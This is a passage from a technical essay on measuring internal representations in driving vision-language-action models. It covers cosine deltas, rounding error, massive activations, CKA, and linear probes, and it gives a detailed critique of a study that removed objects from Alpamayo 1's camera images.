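Rounding error also affects very small cosine deltas. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a cosine delta can be negative only through rounding. The values of about −10⁻⁷ that Panda and colleagues report in the vision encoder are the size of the rounding error in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number below 1 is about 0.996, so computing the cosine in that format would round a delta of 0.0002 to zero. It is safer to convert both vectors to higher precision, scale each to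 length one, subtract them and take half the squared length of the result. This equals the cosine delta exactly, but rounding cannot make it negative, and it preserves small differences.

### A few very large coordinates

Suppose an edit changes a hidden state from (100, 1, 0) to (100, 0, 1). The last two coordinates have swapped, but the dot product is 10,000 and each squared length is 10,001, so the cosine delta is only 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. Without the first coordinate, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine delta is 1.

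The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases, since a coordinate that doesn't change adds nothing to it. The relative distance does shrink, from 141% to 1.4%. More generally, if one coordinate has the same value c in both runs, and the remaining coordinates have length a in both runs and a cosine delta of δ_rest between them, then

δ = δ_rest · a² / (a² + c²).

Real transformers have coordinates like this. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined four language models whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. It measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity of two tokens, averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, the largest coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation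 of 0.77.

A large coordinate that stays constant is a fairly mild problem. It shrinks every cosine delta at that layer by about the same factor, so an edit with a bigger effect on the other coordinates still gets a bigger delta. A large coordinate that varies is worse because it can determine which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by removing the coordinate that contributed most to the similarities and recomputing them. In XLNet's last layer, the new values explained 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors with no dominant coordinate, they explained 99.8%.

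*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports even larger values, though on only a few tokens, usually the starting token and often punctuation. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is 0.2. Suppose a token has both of these values and its other 4,094 coordinates are typically about 0.5 in size. Replacing all the other coordinates with unrelated numbers would give a cosine delta of about 0.0001. Changing only the largest value, by 141 (its standard deviation across 100 texts), would give about 0.0003. A delta of 0.0002 at such a token could therefore come from a change in one coordinate or in nearly all of them.

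These huge values seem to act as constants and hold little information about the input. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in an early layer, LLaMA2-7B stopped working, but when they set them to their averages, its performance hardly changed. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates one at a time in the last four layers of their models. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had very little influence on the predictions.

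Most of this evidence comes from text models, but Sun and colleagues also found massive values in many vision transformers. These values appeared at fixed coordinates, on patches that varied from image to image. An edit might therefore move one of them to another patch, which would produce a large distance with little connection to the pedestrian.

Mao and colleagues explain how such a jump could happen within one layer. They studied six language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and traced the massive values to a single coordinate of the input to one early feed-forward network. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, that coordinate was 8.8 for a token that developed massive values and between about −0.8 and 1.0 for the other four tokens in the example. When the coordinate is large, the network's output grows roughly with its square, and its largest values reach about 400. If an edit halved the coordinate,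 the massive values would fall to about a quarter. On a layer-by-layer plot, the resulting difference between the runs could look like a sign that the model recognised the object at that layer.

Panda and colleagues do not report the size of individual coordinates in Alpamayo 1. Plotting these sizes for the handoff token and a sample of image tokens would show whether the model's small cosine deltas have this problem.

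### Correcting for large coordinates

Centring means subtracting an average hidden state, computed for the same layer and token position, from both h and h′. The average has to come from a separate set of scenes. If an experimenter averages only the original and edited hidden states, the two centred vectors point in opposite directions and the cosine delta is 2, whatever the edit did.

Centring removes a coordinate's constant part but not its variation. Scaling each coordinate deals with both. With μⱼ and σⱼ as the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j over the reference scenes,

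zⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ.

The experimenter then compares z and z′ in place of h and h′. Timkey and van Schijndel tried both corrections on language models and checked whether the similarities between words came closer to human ratings. Scaling each coordinate worked best, improving the match in every layer except the early ones of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary a lot. Removing the directions of greatest variance usually helped too, as did replacing each number with its rank. Human word ratings are not a natural standard for a driving model, but centring would fail there for the same reason wherever a large coordinate varies a lot.

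Scaling also has drawbacks. A coordinate that barely varies over the reference scenes has a tiny σⱼ, so a trivial change in it counts as a large one. Single coordinates may also be the wrong units to scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A model may well represent "pedestrian ahead" as a combination of many coordinates, and scaling each one separately changes how much that combination counts.

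An experimenter can also divide an edit's cosine delta by the noise floor, measured from harmless edits at the same layer and token. If removing a pedestrian gives a delta of 0.0002 and repainting equal areas of road gives 0.00002, the ratio is 10, or about 3.2 in terms of distance. A constant large coordinate shrinks both deltas by nearly the same factor, so it mostly drops out of the ratio. If that coordinate fluctuates with every edit, it can still hide a real response, so the coordinates need scaling first. When the harmless edits produce almost no difference, the ratio becomes unstable, and reporting how many of them exceeded the delta from removing the pedestrian is better.

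### Measures that compare whole sets of scenes

Subtracting h from h′ makes sense because both come from the same layer of the same network. The 500th coordinate in Alpamayo 1 has no particular relation to the 500th in Alpamayo 1.5, so researchers compare different networks by running many scenes through both and checking whether scenes that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

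Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to do this. Let X hold the hidden states of n scenes in one network, one scene per row, and let Y hold those of the same scenes in the other. After subtracting the mean of every column, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F),

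where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is another way to calculate the same number. For each network, make an n-by-n table of dot products between scenes. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. It runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the two tables have the same pattern.

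Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, also compares two tables of this kind, but the researcher chooses how to measure the similarity between scenes and between tables. Procrustes distance compares the hidden states directly. It rotates or reflects one set, Y, to fit the other, X, as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖_F, where Q can be any rotation or reflection.

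| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine delta | Did this edit turn this token's hidden state? | Change in length |
| Linear CKA | Do two sets arrange the same scenes in the same pattern? | Rotation, overall scale, a shift shared by all scenes |
| Representational similarity analysis | Are the same pairs of scenes similar in both sets? | Depends on the chosen distance; usually rotation |
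| Procrustes distance | How far apart are two sets after the best rotation? | Rotation; also shared shifts if centred and scale if normalised |

Measures such as CKA are a poor choice for matched pairs. Suppose X holds the hidden states of 200 original scenes and Y those of the edited versions, and removing the pedestrian adds the same vector to the hidden state in every scene. This would be an ideal result because it would show a consistent internal response to pedestrians. But CKA subtracts the column means, which removes the added vector, so CKA is exactly 1, as it would be if the edit had done nothing. The cosine deltas, in contrast, would generally be above zero.

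If the edit adds that vector in only half the scenes, CKA can fall close to zero. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) analysed this kind of shift in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. In one experiment they made two clouds of 10,000 points each and moved one cloud without changing the arrangement inside either. CKA quickly dropped below 0.2. They also proved that moving a single point far enough can make CKA very low, however well the other points match.

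CKA can also miss changes that matter. In earlier work by Ding and colleagues, cited by Davari and colleagues, removing low-variance directions from a representation barely affected CKA but made it much harder to read information out of what remained. Davari and colleagues themselves retrained an image classifier to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers, including pictures of a Christmas tree and a sword. Accuracy started at 85.9% and never fell below 85.3%. The experiment shows that very different CKA values can go with nearly the same behaviour, but not that CKA usually misleads, because ordinary training doesn't aim for such patterns.

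The number of scenes also matters. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear transformations, such as canonical correlation analysis, can't distinguish between sets of hidden states with linearly independent rows once the states have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. SMTS has 384 coordinates, so 300 scenes would be too few for such a measure. CKA doesn't have this limit but still needs a fair amount of data. In tests on ImageNet photographs, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that scores from most versions of CKA stabilized at about ten images per class, or 10,000 in all. Matched-pair datasets for driving are usually smaller.

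There is no general threshold for a good CKA score either. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* with a score based on triples of inputs. The score is the share of triples for which the two representations agree on whether the first input is closer to the second than to the third. It is 1 for perfect agreement and, if ties are rare, about 0.5 for unrelated representations. One extreme outlier among 1,000 inputs can change it by at most 0.003. But like CKA, it describes a whole set of scenes rather than individual ones.

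A pointwise measure in *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) gives each input its own score, based on the input's similarity to all the other inputs in each representation. An experimenter could use it to find the scenes that two driving models represent most differently. To look for a finding from layer 20 of Alpamayo 1 in Alpamayo 1.5, the experimenter could first use CKA to find which layer of the newer model most resembles layer 20.

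### Why layers and modules do not share a scale

A curve of cosine deltas invites the reader to compare one layer with the next. But a transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so that

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

where F_ℓ stands for the attention and feed-forward steps of layer ℓ. The difference between the two runs, d_ℓ = h′_ℓ − h_ℓ, then follows

d_ℓ = d_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h′_{ℓ−1}) − F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}).

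If a layer adds the same vector to both runs, the difference between them stays the same, but the hidden states may still grow. Suppose the two runs differ by a vector of length 2 when the hidden states have length 10, so the relative distance is 20% and the cosine delta is 0.02. Later layers add the same vectors to both runs until the hidden states have length 40. The relative distance is now 5% and the cosine delta is about 0.00125, one sixteenth of what it was, but the Euclidean distance is still 2. A fall in relative distance or cosine delta is therefore weak evidence that the network has suppressed the difference, so the Euclidean distance is worth plotting too.

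Large coordinates also change in size with depth. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues saw the massive values appear suddenly at layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink. At a token that has them, cosine deltas would be very small through the middle of the network and could rise near the end simply because the large values had shrunk.

The scale of the cosine delta can differ a lot even between neighbouring layers. Timkey and van Schijndel found that two random tokens in XLNet had an average cosine similarity of 0.887 at layer 10 and 0.981 at layer 11, so the average delta was 0.113 at layer 10 and 0.019 at layer 11. An edit with a delta of 0.019 would therefore change a token as much as swapping it for a random one at layer 11, but only about a sixth as much at layer 10.

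A driving researcher can build the same baseline from many pairs of unrelated scenes by comparing the tokens at the same position in each pair and averaging the cosine delta at each layer. Dividing the edit's delta by this average gives the change as a fraction of the normal variation between scenes. At each layer, harmless edits provide a lower reference point and unrelated scenes provide an upper one.

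Comparing modules is harder still. The modules of Alpamayo 1 have separate weights, and a token in the expert represents part of a noisy set of controls instead of a patch of the scene. If both runs start from the same noise, the expert's tokens are identical on entering its first layer at the first denoising step and can differ only after the expert reads the language model's cache. By the last step, the input controls may already differ. A cosine delta for the expert therefore depends on the denoising step as well as the layer.

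Panda and colleagues nevertheless compare the expert's divergence with the delta at the handoff token and describe the expert as an amplifier. A large ratio between two cosine deltas can arise without amplification. In the three-coordinate example, a module that discarded the first coordinate would increase the delta ten-thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 1, without enlarging the difference. Squaring also exaggerates the ratio, since a hundredfold increase in cosine delta is only a tenfold increase in relative distance.

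A change of scale affects the ranking of edits by effect less than it affects the sizes of those effects. An experimenter can rank fifty removals by their effect at one layer and again at another layer or in another module, then correlate the two rankings. A high correlation would show that the same removals have relatively large effects in both places, whatever the units. To find out whether the model uses a difference at a given layer, the experimenter has to change the hidden state there and see whether the path changes, which is the purpose of activation patching.

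## A worked case: removing objects from Alpamayo 1's view

In July 2026, Panda and colleagues published a layer-by-layer comparison of Alpamayo 1 on original and edited images. They removed objects from street scenes one at a time, measured how far the planned path moved, and then looked for the change in the vision encoder, the language model and the trajectory expert. Some of the path results are believable, although the study has no noise floor. Most of the layer results have simpler explanations than those in the paper, and one is very probably a measurement error.

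### Design

The scenes come from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore. An object detector found the frame with the most objects in each drive, and the researchers kept 210 of these frames, each with 6 to 32 objects. A segmentation model outlined every object, and Google's Gemini image tool filled each outline with plausible background. This produced the 3,062 matched pairs of Counter-nuScenes, an average of 14.6 per frame.

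Crowded frames provide many edits per scene, but they also make it more likely that a car has several sufficient reasons to wait.

For each image, the model draws K sample paths, which the researchers average into a mean path. They measure the trajectory shift between the mean paths for the original and edited images in two ways: averaged over all waypoints (the average shift) and at the last waypoint (the final shift). They use the mean because picking the best of K samples, as minADE does, would let one unusually good sample determine an edited scene's score. Within each frame, they rank the objects by average shift. They run the whole procedure with three different random seeds.

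In all of these runs, the model received a single image from the front camera, and the researchers set the other cameras' inputs to zero. This kept a removed pedestrian from remaining visible in another view or an earlier frame. But NVIDIA warns in the model card that Alpamayo 1 is "primarily trained and only tested" with four frames from each of four cameras. The sequence length of 3,006 tokens implies that the model still received sixteen images, so most of them must have been black. If the same image filled all four front-camera slots, the street also appeared frozen, even though the record of past motion could show the car moving.

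Missing images can have a large effect on this model. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) blanked the model's camera inputs on NVIDIA's driving data, and the path moved by 3.24 m on average. Zeroing only some of the cameras may have a smaller effect, but the model could still respond to a pedestrian differently than it would with all of them.

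Manalu and colleagues also removed objects without blanking cameras, by erasing each object from every frame and view in which it appeared. To choose an editing tool, they had five people rate the results of three candidates, and the best averaged 4.61 out of 5. They then checked the final edits by hand and discarded any that left a recognisable trace, such as the glow of a tail light. They used the same seed for both runs of each pair.

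### How far the path moved

Across all 3,062 removals, the path moved by an average of 0.41 m and its end point by an average of 1.17 m. The table gives the averages by class and how often removing an object of that class produced the largest average shift in its frame.

| Class | Objects | Average shift (m) | Final shift (m) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 1.889 | 19.1% |
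| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 1.454 | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 1.419 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 1.399 | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 1.318 | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 1.022 | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.984 | 5.0% |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.759 | 0% |

A few large shifts account for much of these averages. A quarter of the car removals moved the path by less than 0.054 m and three quarters by less than 0.393 m, but one moved it by 7.78 m. The high average for fire hydrants comes from only 17 objects. None of them ranked first in its frame, so they may have been in frames where every removal produced a large shift.

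The last column is more informative because it compares objects within the same frame. With 210 first places among 3,062 objects, a randomly chosen object would rank first 6.9% of the time. Buses ranked first at 2.8 times that rate, and trucks at 2.4 times. People and traffic lights were barely above chance, and cars were below it. The model therefore seems to react more when large vehicles are removed, but there is little sign that it gives special weight to people or traffic lights.

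Objects that ranked first covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those ranked second and under 5,000 for those below fifth. Panda and colleagues conclude that larger objects have more causal influence, but removing a larger object also means inventing more background, which could move the path by itself. Repainting equally large areas of empty road or building would separate the two effects. Across all objects, the correlation between size and average shift was only 0.25, so size explains about 6% of the variation.

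### Red and green lights

Removing a red light moved the path by 0.758 m on average, compared with 0.229 m for a green light. At the end of the path, the shifts were 2.241 m and 0.672 m. The researchers' colour classifier assigned a colour to only 119 of the 531 lights because many were dark, overexposed or mostly grey housing.

The natural explanation is that removing a red light gives the car less reason to wait, whereas removing a green light leaves the road as open as before. Panda and colleagues instead suggest that a car waiting at a red light has a more predictable path, so removing an object there causes a larger shift. If they are right, removing a parked car from a red-light scene should also have a large effect. They could check this with their existing images by comparing the effect of removing each light with the effect of removing other objects in the same frame.

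That comparison would also help rule out random variation, which could be especially large at a red light. Suppose that in each sampled path the car is equally likely to stay put or drive 30 m. With six samples, the end point of the mean path has a standard deviation of about 6 m. If the model ran twice on the same unedited image, the two mean paths would typically end about 7 m apart, three times the shift reported for red lights.

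### Rankings that change with the seed

Only 5.7% of the objects kept the same rank across the three seeds, and 39.7% of the top-three objects stayed in the top three. On average, an object's highest and lowest ranks were 4.7 places apart. Panda and colleagues take this to mean that the model "rarely takes cues from a single object".

The rankings are still far from random. If three runs had each ranked the objects at random, only about 0.5% of objects would have kept the same rank in all three, and the average gap between an object's highest and lowest rank would have been about 7.3 places. So the edits or the scenes' fixed properties must have had some consistent effect.

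Random sampling could explain much of the remaining instability even if the model's path did depend on one object. The study doesn't report rerunning an unedited image with a new seed, so it doesn't directly measure how far the path moves by chance. It gives the three seeds but doesn't state whether the original and edited runs used the same starting noise, or what K, the number of samples in each mean, was.

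The tests on Alpamayo 1.5 described earlier give a rough estimate of how much difference chance can produce. Changing only the expert's noise moved a single path by 0.68 m on average. If the samples are independent, averaging K of them divides this by about √K, so two four-sample means would differ by about 0.34 m and two sixteen-sample means by about 0.17 m. Chance alone could therefore produce an average as large as the study's 0.41 m with one sample per image, the default in NVIDIA's example notebook for Alpamayo 1, but not with sixteen.

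These figures are only a guide, because the successor model was tested on different scenes and with fixed reasoning text. Chance can't have moved the path by close to 0.68 m in every scene, since many removals had tiny effects. But the noise floor probably varies between scenes, and it may be highest in the scenes with the largest shifts.

A related result has a similar problem. In each frame, the researchers took the object with the largest average shift and calculated how many standard deviations that shift was above the frame's mean. The result averaged 2.43 across frames, which they read as a sign that one object usually has a disproportionate influence. But the largest value in any skewed set tends to stand out. If the 15 shifts in a frame were random draws from an exponential distribution, a common skewed shape, the largest would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

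The highest value in the study was 4.52, and Panda and colleagues attribute such extremes to sparse scenes with one isolated object. That explanation can't be right, because among n numbers, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. The highest possible value in a frame with six objects is therefore 2.24, and a value of 4.52 requires at least 22 objects.

### Changes in accuracy

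The researchers also compared the model's best sample path with the human driver's path. For 1,468 of 2,975 objects (49.3%), the best path came closer to the human's after they removed the object. They see this as evidence that the model doesn't simply follow the most safety-critical road user.

This would also happen if each removal changed the accuracy at random. Tossing 2,975 coins gives 1,488 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 27. The size of the shift didn't predict the change in accuracy either. Among the objects with the largest shifts, the correlation between the two was 0.03.

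The object counts in the paper don't quite match. The accuracy analysis covers 2,975 objects, although there are 3,062 image pairs. The "top 25%" by average shift contains 360 objects, but a quarter of 2,975 is about 744. Filtering may explain some of these differences, but they make the percentages harder to check.

### The vision encoder's negative deltas

For the internal comparison, Panda and colleagues measured the vision encoder at three of its 27 blocks. The average cosine delta at the removed objects' patches was around −10⁻⁷ for every class of object. They take the negative values to mean that the inpainted region is "more self-consistent" than the original.

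Only rounding can make a cosine delta negative, and it would produce values of this size. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 1 is about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a cosine rounded up to it gives a delta of −1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

The caption of the researchers' figure defines the encoder curve as one minus the cosine similarity of the original and inpainted states, as it does for the language model. Another quantity would fit their description better and could be negative. For example, they could have measured how similar the patches in a region are to each other in each image, and subtracted one result from the other.

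If that definition is correct, the encoder's hidden states were practically the same before and after the edit. Rounding could not have hidden a larger change, because even a delta of 0.00001 would have appeared as a positive number a hundred times the rounding error. Large constant coordinates are also unlikely to have hidden one, because shrinking a delta of 0.1 to 10⁻⁷ would require their combined length to be about a thousand times that of the rest of the vector.

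But painting out a bus must change the encoder's output at the bus's position. The language model receives the images only through this encoder, and the language model's hidden states at those positions changed. Random sampling can't explain this, because the image tokens come before any generated text.

The encoder measurement therefore probably compared the wrong vectors. The software may have saved the same run twice, or read patches from a zeroed camera, whose black images were identical in both runs. NVIDIA's example lists the front-left camera before the front-wide one, so a program that took the first image in the sequence could have read a black image. Only checking the analysis code or repeating the measurement could show what happened.

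Panda and colleagues also infer that the encoder doesn't distinguish between kinds of object, because the curves were identical for all classes. They report correlations of −0.41 to +0.13 between late encoder deltas and early language-model deltas, and conclude that the signal doesn't carry over cleanly. If the encoder deltas are rounding errors, however, weak correlations are to be expected, and the identical curves don't show whether the encoder distinguishes between kinds of object.

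### The language model after layer 15

In the language model, the cosine deltas at the removed objects' positions stayed flat from layer 0 to layer 15. They then rose for some classes, reaching about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks at layer 35. For cars and bicycles, they remained near zero throughout. This pattern does not establish that the model starts to recognise vehicles at layer 15.

The flat start is odd, though, because the tokens covering a removed bus describe different pixels in the two images and should differ as soon as they enter the language model. Large constant coordinates could hide the difference in the early layers. Selecting the wrong tokens could also produce this pattern. If the software read the tokens of a black image that came after the edited one in the sequence, those tokens would start out identical and differ only once attention had brought in information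 from the edited image.

The later split between classes may be due to object size. Each token covers about 8,000 pixels of a nuScenes photograph, which measures 1600 by 900. If the researchers counted mask pixels at that resolution, objects ranked below fifth in their frames were on average smaller than one token. Removing a distant car would then change an area smaller than one token, while removing a nearby bus would change several whole tokens. Comparing a close car with a distant bus of the same size in the image would show whether class also matters.

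For buses, the average delta over all 180 tokens of the image was well above the average at the bus's own position. Panda and colleagues suggest that the model reinterprets the surroundings when a large vehicle disappears, which is plausible because a bus can hide much of a street. But the image tool might also have altered pixels outside the bus's outline, and comparing the pixels there would show whether it did. A very large activation that moved from one patch to another could also produce the higher image-wide average.

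### The peak at the last token

At the last token, the difference between the two runs peaked at layers 20 to 25 and then fell. The median cosine delta at the end was 0.0002, equivalent to a relative distance of about 2%. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model detects that the object is missing and then suppresses the difference, so that its state ends up much the same in both runs.

A falling cosine delta is weak evidence of this without the Euclidean distances, which the paper does not give.

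Even if the Euclidean distance shrinks too, the reason may simply be that the final layers at this position prepare the next piece of text. If the next word is the same in both runs, their hidden states should become more alike, however different the scenes are.

It is also unclear which token the researchers measured. The paper describes it as the last one before the trajectory expert, which should come after the written reasoning. But the reasoning varies in length, and the paper gives a fixed sequence length of 3,006 tokens, which is also the length of the input alone. If the researchers measured the last token of the input, the reasoning came afterwards and could have passed further differences to the expert.

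Whether a difference of 0.0002 is small depends on how much this token normally varies. If two unrelated street scenes typically differed by 0.0004 at this token, removing one pedestrian would produce half the usual difference between scenes. The 0.0002 figure alone therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that most removals "barely register".

### Four groups from two medians

Panda and colleagues next grouped the removals by the cosine delta at the handoff token and the absolute change in minADE. They split each measure at its median and called the four resulting combinations "propagation regimes".

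| Regime | Handoff delta | Change in minADE | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | High | High | 33.0% |
| Transparent | Low | Low | 33.1% |
| Decoupled | High | Low | 16.9% |
| Silent | Low | High | 16.9% |

Splitting any two quantities at their medians produces four groups. If the quantities were unrelated, each group would contain 25% of the removals. Because half the removals fall on either side of each median, any one group's share determines the other three. The coupled share is 33%, so the transparent share must also be 33%, and the other two must be 17% each.

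Let p be the coupled share. The correlation between the two high-or-low labels is

φ = 4p − 1 = 4 × 0.33 − 1 = 0.32.

A single smooth relationship could produce the same shares. If two quantities have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of cases above both medians is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). A share of 33% corresponds to ρ = 0.48. The result is evidence of a moderate association between the handoff token and the change in accuracy, but not of four separate mechanisms. Two removals with handoff deltas of 0.00019 and 0.00021 would fall into different regimes, even though they may hardly differ.

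Another problem is that minADE measures the model's error, not how far its path moves. Suppose the model plans a path half a metre to the left of the human's, then half a metre to the right after the object is removed. The path has shifted by a metre, but the error is the same, so the removal would count as having little effect. The decoupled group may therefore include many cases in which the model acted differently, although the researchers describe the group as cases where the model detects a difference between the scenes but acts the same way.

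When there is one path per image, a large change in error does mean a large shift in the path, because by the triangle inequality the error can't change by more than the path shifts. With several samples, this no longer holds for the mean path. Using the average shift instead of minADE would avoid both problems.

The coupled group contains 66.7% of motorcycle removals, but the dataset has fewer than 15 motorcycles, so that percentage is imprecise. The group also contains 62.9% of bus removals. No whole number of the 47 buses in the main table gives that percentage, but 22 out of 35 does, so the internal analysis may have used a smaller set of images.

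### Is the trajectory expert an amplifier?

Panda and colleagues found that the expert diverged more than the handoff token in every removal. The median ratio of expert divergence to token divergence was between 47 and 106, depending on the class, and the ratio exceeded 1,000 in some silent cases. They call the expert a "sensitive nonlinear amplifier" that turns very small differences into large ones.

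The paper doesn't define the ratio. If it divides one cosine delta by another, a ratio of 1,000 means the angle between hidden states is about 32 times as large, since √1000 ≈ 32. By the same conversion, the median ratios of 47 to 106 become 7 to 10. If it divides a shift in metres by a cosine delta, its size depends on the unit of length. In one silent case, with a shift of 1.18 m, dividing by a handoff delta of 0.0001 would give 11,800, or 1,180,000 if the shift were in centimetres.

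Silent cases are also bound to have high ratios. The researchers selected them for having small handoff deltas, and then divided by those deltas.

The expert's starting noise might also contribute. If it differed between the original and edited runs, the expert's hidden states would differ even without an edit, and the ratio would be large for every removal. The unedited rerun would test this too.

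More importantly, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)* confirms that the expert uses the language model's key-value cache. The expert can therefore pick up a change directly from the image tokens, so a silent case can be explained without amplification or a hidden route.

Panda and colleagues are right that some influence bypasses the handoff token. They say the silent cases point to pathways that existing probes can't resolve, but the image-token deltas they had already computed are an obvious place to look. If silent removals with large path shifts also have large deltas at the image tokens, those tokens are a likely route, and activation patching could test this.

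### What the logit lens found

The logit lens applies a language model's final word-prediction step to hidden states from earlier layers. Panda and colleagues used it to measure the probability of an object's class name, such as "bus", at the tokens for the object's position, before and after the object was removed. The probabilities differed by only about 10⁻⁵, and "bus" was sometimes more probable after the bus was removed. They conclude that the model does not represent object identity as a word-level concept "at any layer", and that its image tokens encode geometry and relationships instead.

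The negative result is useful because it suggests that this method can't locate objects in Alpamayo 1's image tokens. But the conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The researchers applied the logit lens only at selected layers. A hidden state could also contain the class in a form that the word-prediction step doesn't decode, especially at image positions, where the model has no word to predict. And the researchers searched only for class names, so the tests provide no evidence about geometry or relationships.

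Some part of the model must also turn visual information into words, because the model names objects in its written reasoning. When Manalu and colleagues removed an object that the reasoning had mentioned, the new text no longer referred to it.

### Limitations and surviving results

Panda and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They tested one model with one camera view, and they note that cosine deltas and the logit lens can't identify which computations cause a change in the path. They also warn that an object's effect depends on the rest of the scene, as when a pedestrian and two red lights are each a reason for the car to stop. For these reasons, they trust the patterns across classes more than the ranking of individual objects.

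That seems fair for buses and trucks, which ranked first far more often than chance would predict, even when compared only with objects in the same frame. The larger effect of red lights is plausible but less certain, because it comes from comparing different scenes. Because the rankings are unstable, one run of this method is not enough to identify the object that made the car stop.

The internal results are weaker. The late rise at the positions of buses and trucks could be real, but its connection with layer 15 is doubtful until someone explains the encoder measurements. The moderate association between the handoff token and the change in accuracy is believable, but it could arise without any direct link if both vary greatly from scene to scene.

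Checking much of this would take little compute. Running the 210 original images again with new seeds would provide the missing noise floor for the path and add less than 7% to the number of images in one run. A noise floor for the image tokens would need harmless edits instead of new seeds.

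## Probes: what can be read out of a layer

A cosine delta measures how far an edit turns a hidden state, but not what the change represents. If removing a pedestrian changes a token by 2% in each of two scenes, the two changes may point in the same direction or in unrelated ones. Researchers look for a shared direction by training a probe, a small classifier, on hidden states from many scenes. A probe can succeed when every cosine delta is tiny, as long as the direction of change is consistent, and can fail when the deltas are large but the direction varies from scene to scene.

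### Training a linear probe

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a pedestrian is present, a linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights (one per coordinate), b is a learned offset and p is the estimated probability of "yes". The experimenter collects hidden states from one layer for scenes where the answer is known. Training adjusts w and b to make −log p small for the "yes" scenes and −log(1 − p) small for the "no" scenes, while the driving model's weights stay fixed. The experimenter measures the probe's accuracy on scenes left out of training. With several classes, the probe has one list of weights per class. For a quantity such as speed, it outputs w · h + b directly.

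Training a separate probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. A rise in the curve normally means that a weighted sum can read the probed information more easily, or that attention has copied it to the token the probe reads. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before, so a rise does not normally mean that the network has gained information about the image. A fall may mean that the network has discarded the information, or only that it now holds it in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

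### Road scenes in models that answer questions

The lead researchers of *ReactBench-AD* also carried out a detailed probing study of road scenes. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used the CARLA simulator to render images that differ in one detail only. They studied four concepts, with two tasks for each:

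- presence: whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel is ahead
- count: how many pedestrians or barrels there are, from zero to four
- spatial relationship: which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is walking on
- orientation: whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is moving left or right

They placed the objects at distances from 5 to 50 m and made 500 images per class at each distance. For most tasks, they trained the probes on eight simulated towns, used a ninth town to choose the learning rate and tested on a tenth.

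The study covers five vision-language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions. Three are general-purpose, VST specialises in spatial questions, and DriveFusionQA specialises in driving questions. The study tests them only on text answers, so the results include no trajectories.

Since an image has many tokens, the researchers averaged the tokens' hidden states before training a probe. In the language model, they appended the last token's hidden state to this average, which gave 4,096 numbers. They report a chance-corrected accuracy, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

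Probes could not detect an object's presence in the first layers of the vision encoder, but at distances up to 20 m they detected it almost perfectly by the middle to late layers. Scores were lower at 30 to 50 m, although they partly recovered in the language model. Counts became easier to read in the middle of the language model. In Ovis2.5, the score for counts of pedestrians 10 m away rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to about 87.8% at layer 16.

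The blinker results depend heavily on the averaging. When the researchers averaged over the whole image, the score stayed close to zero throughout the vision encoder, then jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. When they instead averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, the score in the encoder was already about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL at 5 m. Averaging over the whole image had removed the information about which side the light was on, so the jump does not show where the models first detect the lit blinker.

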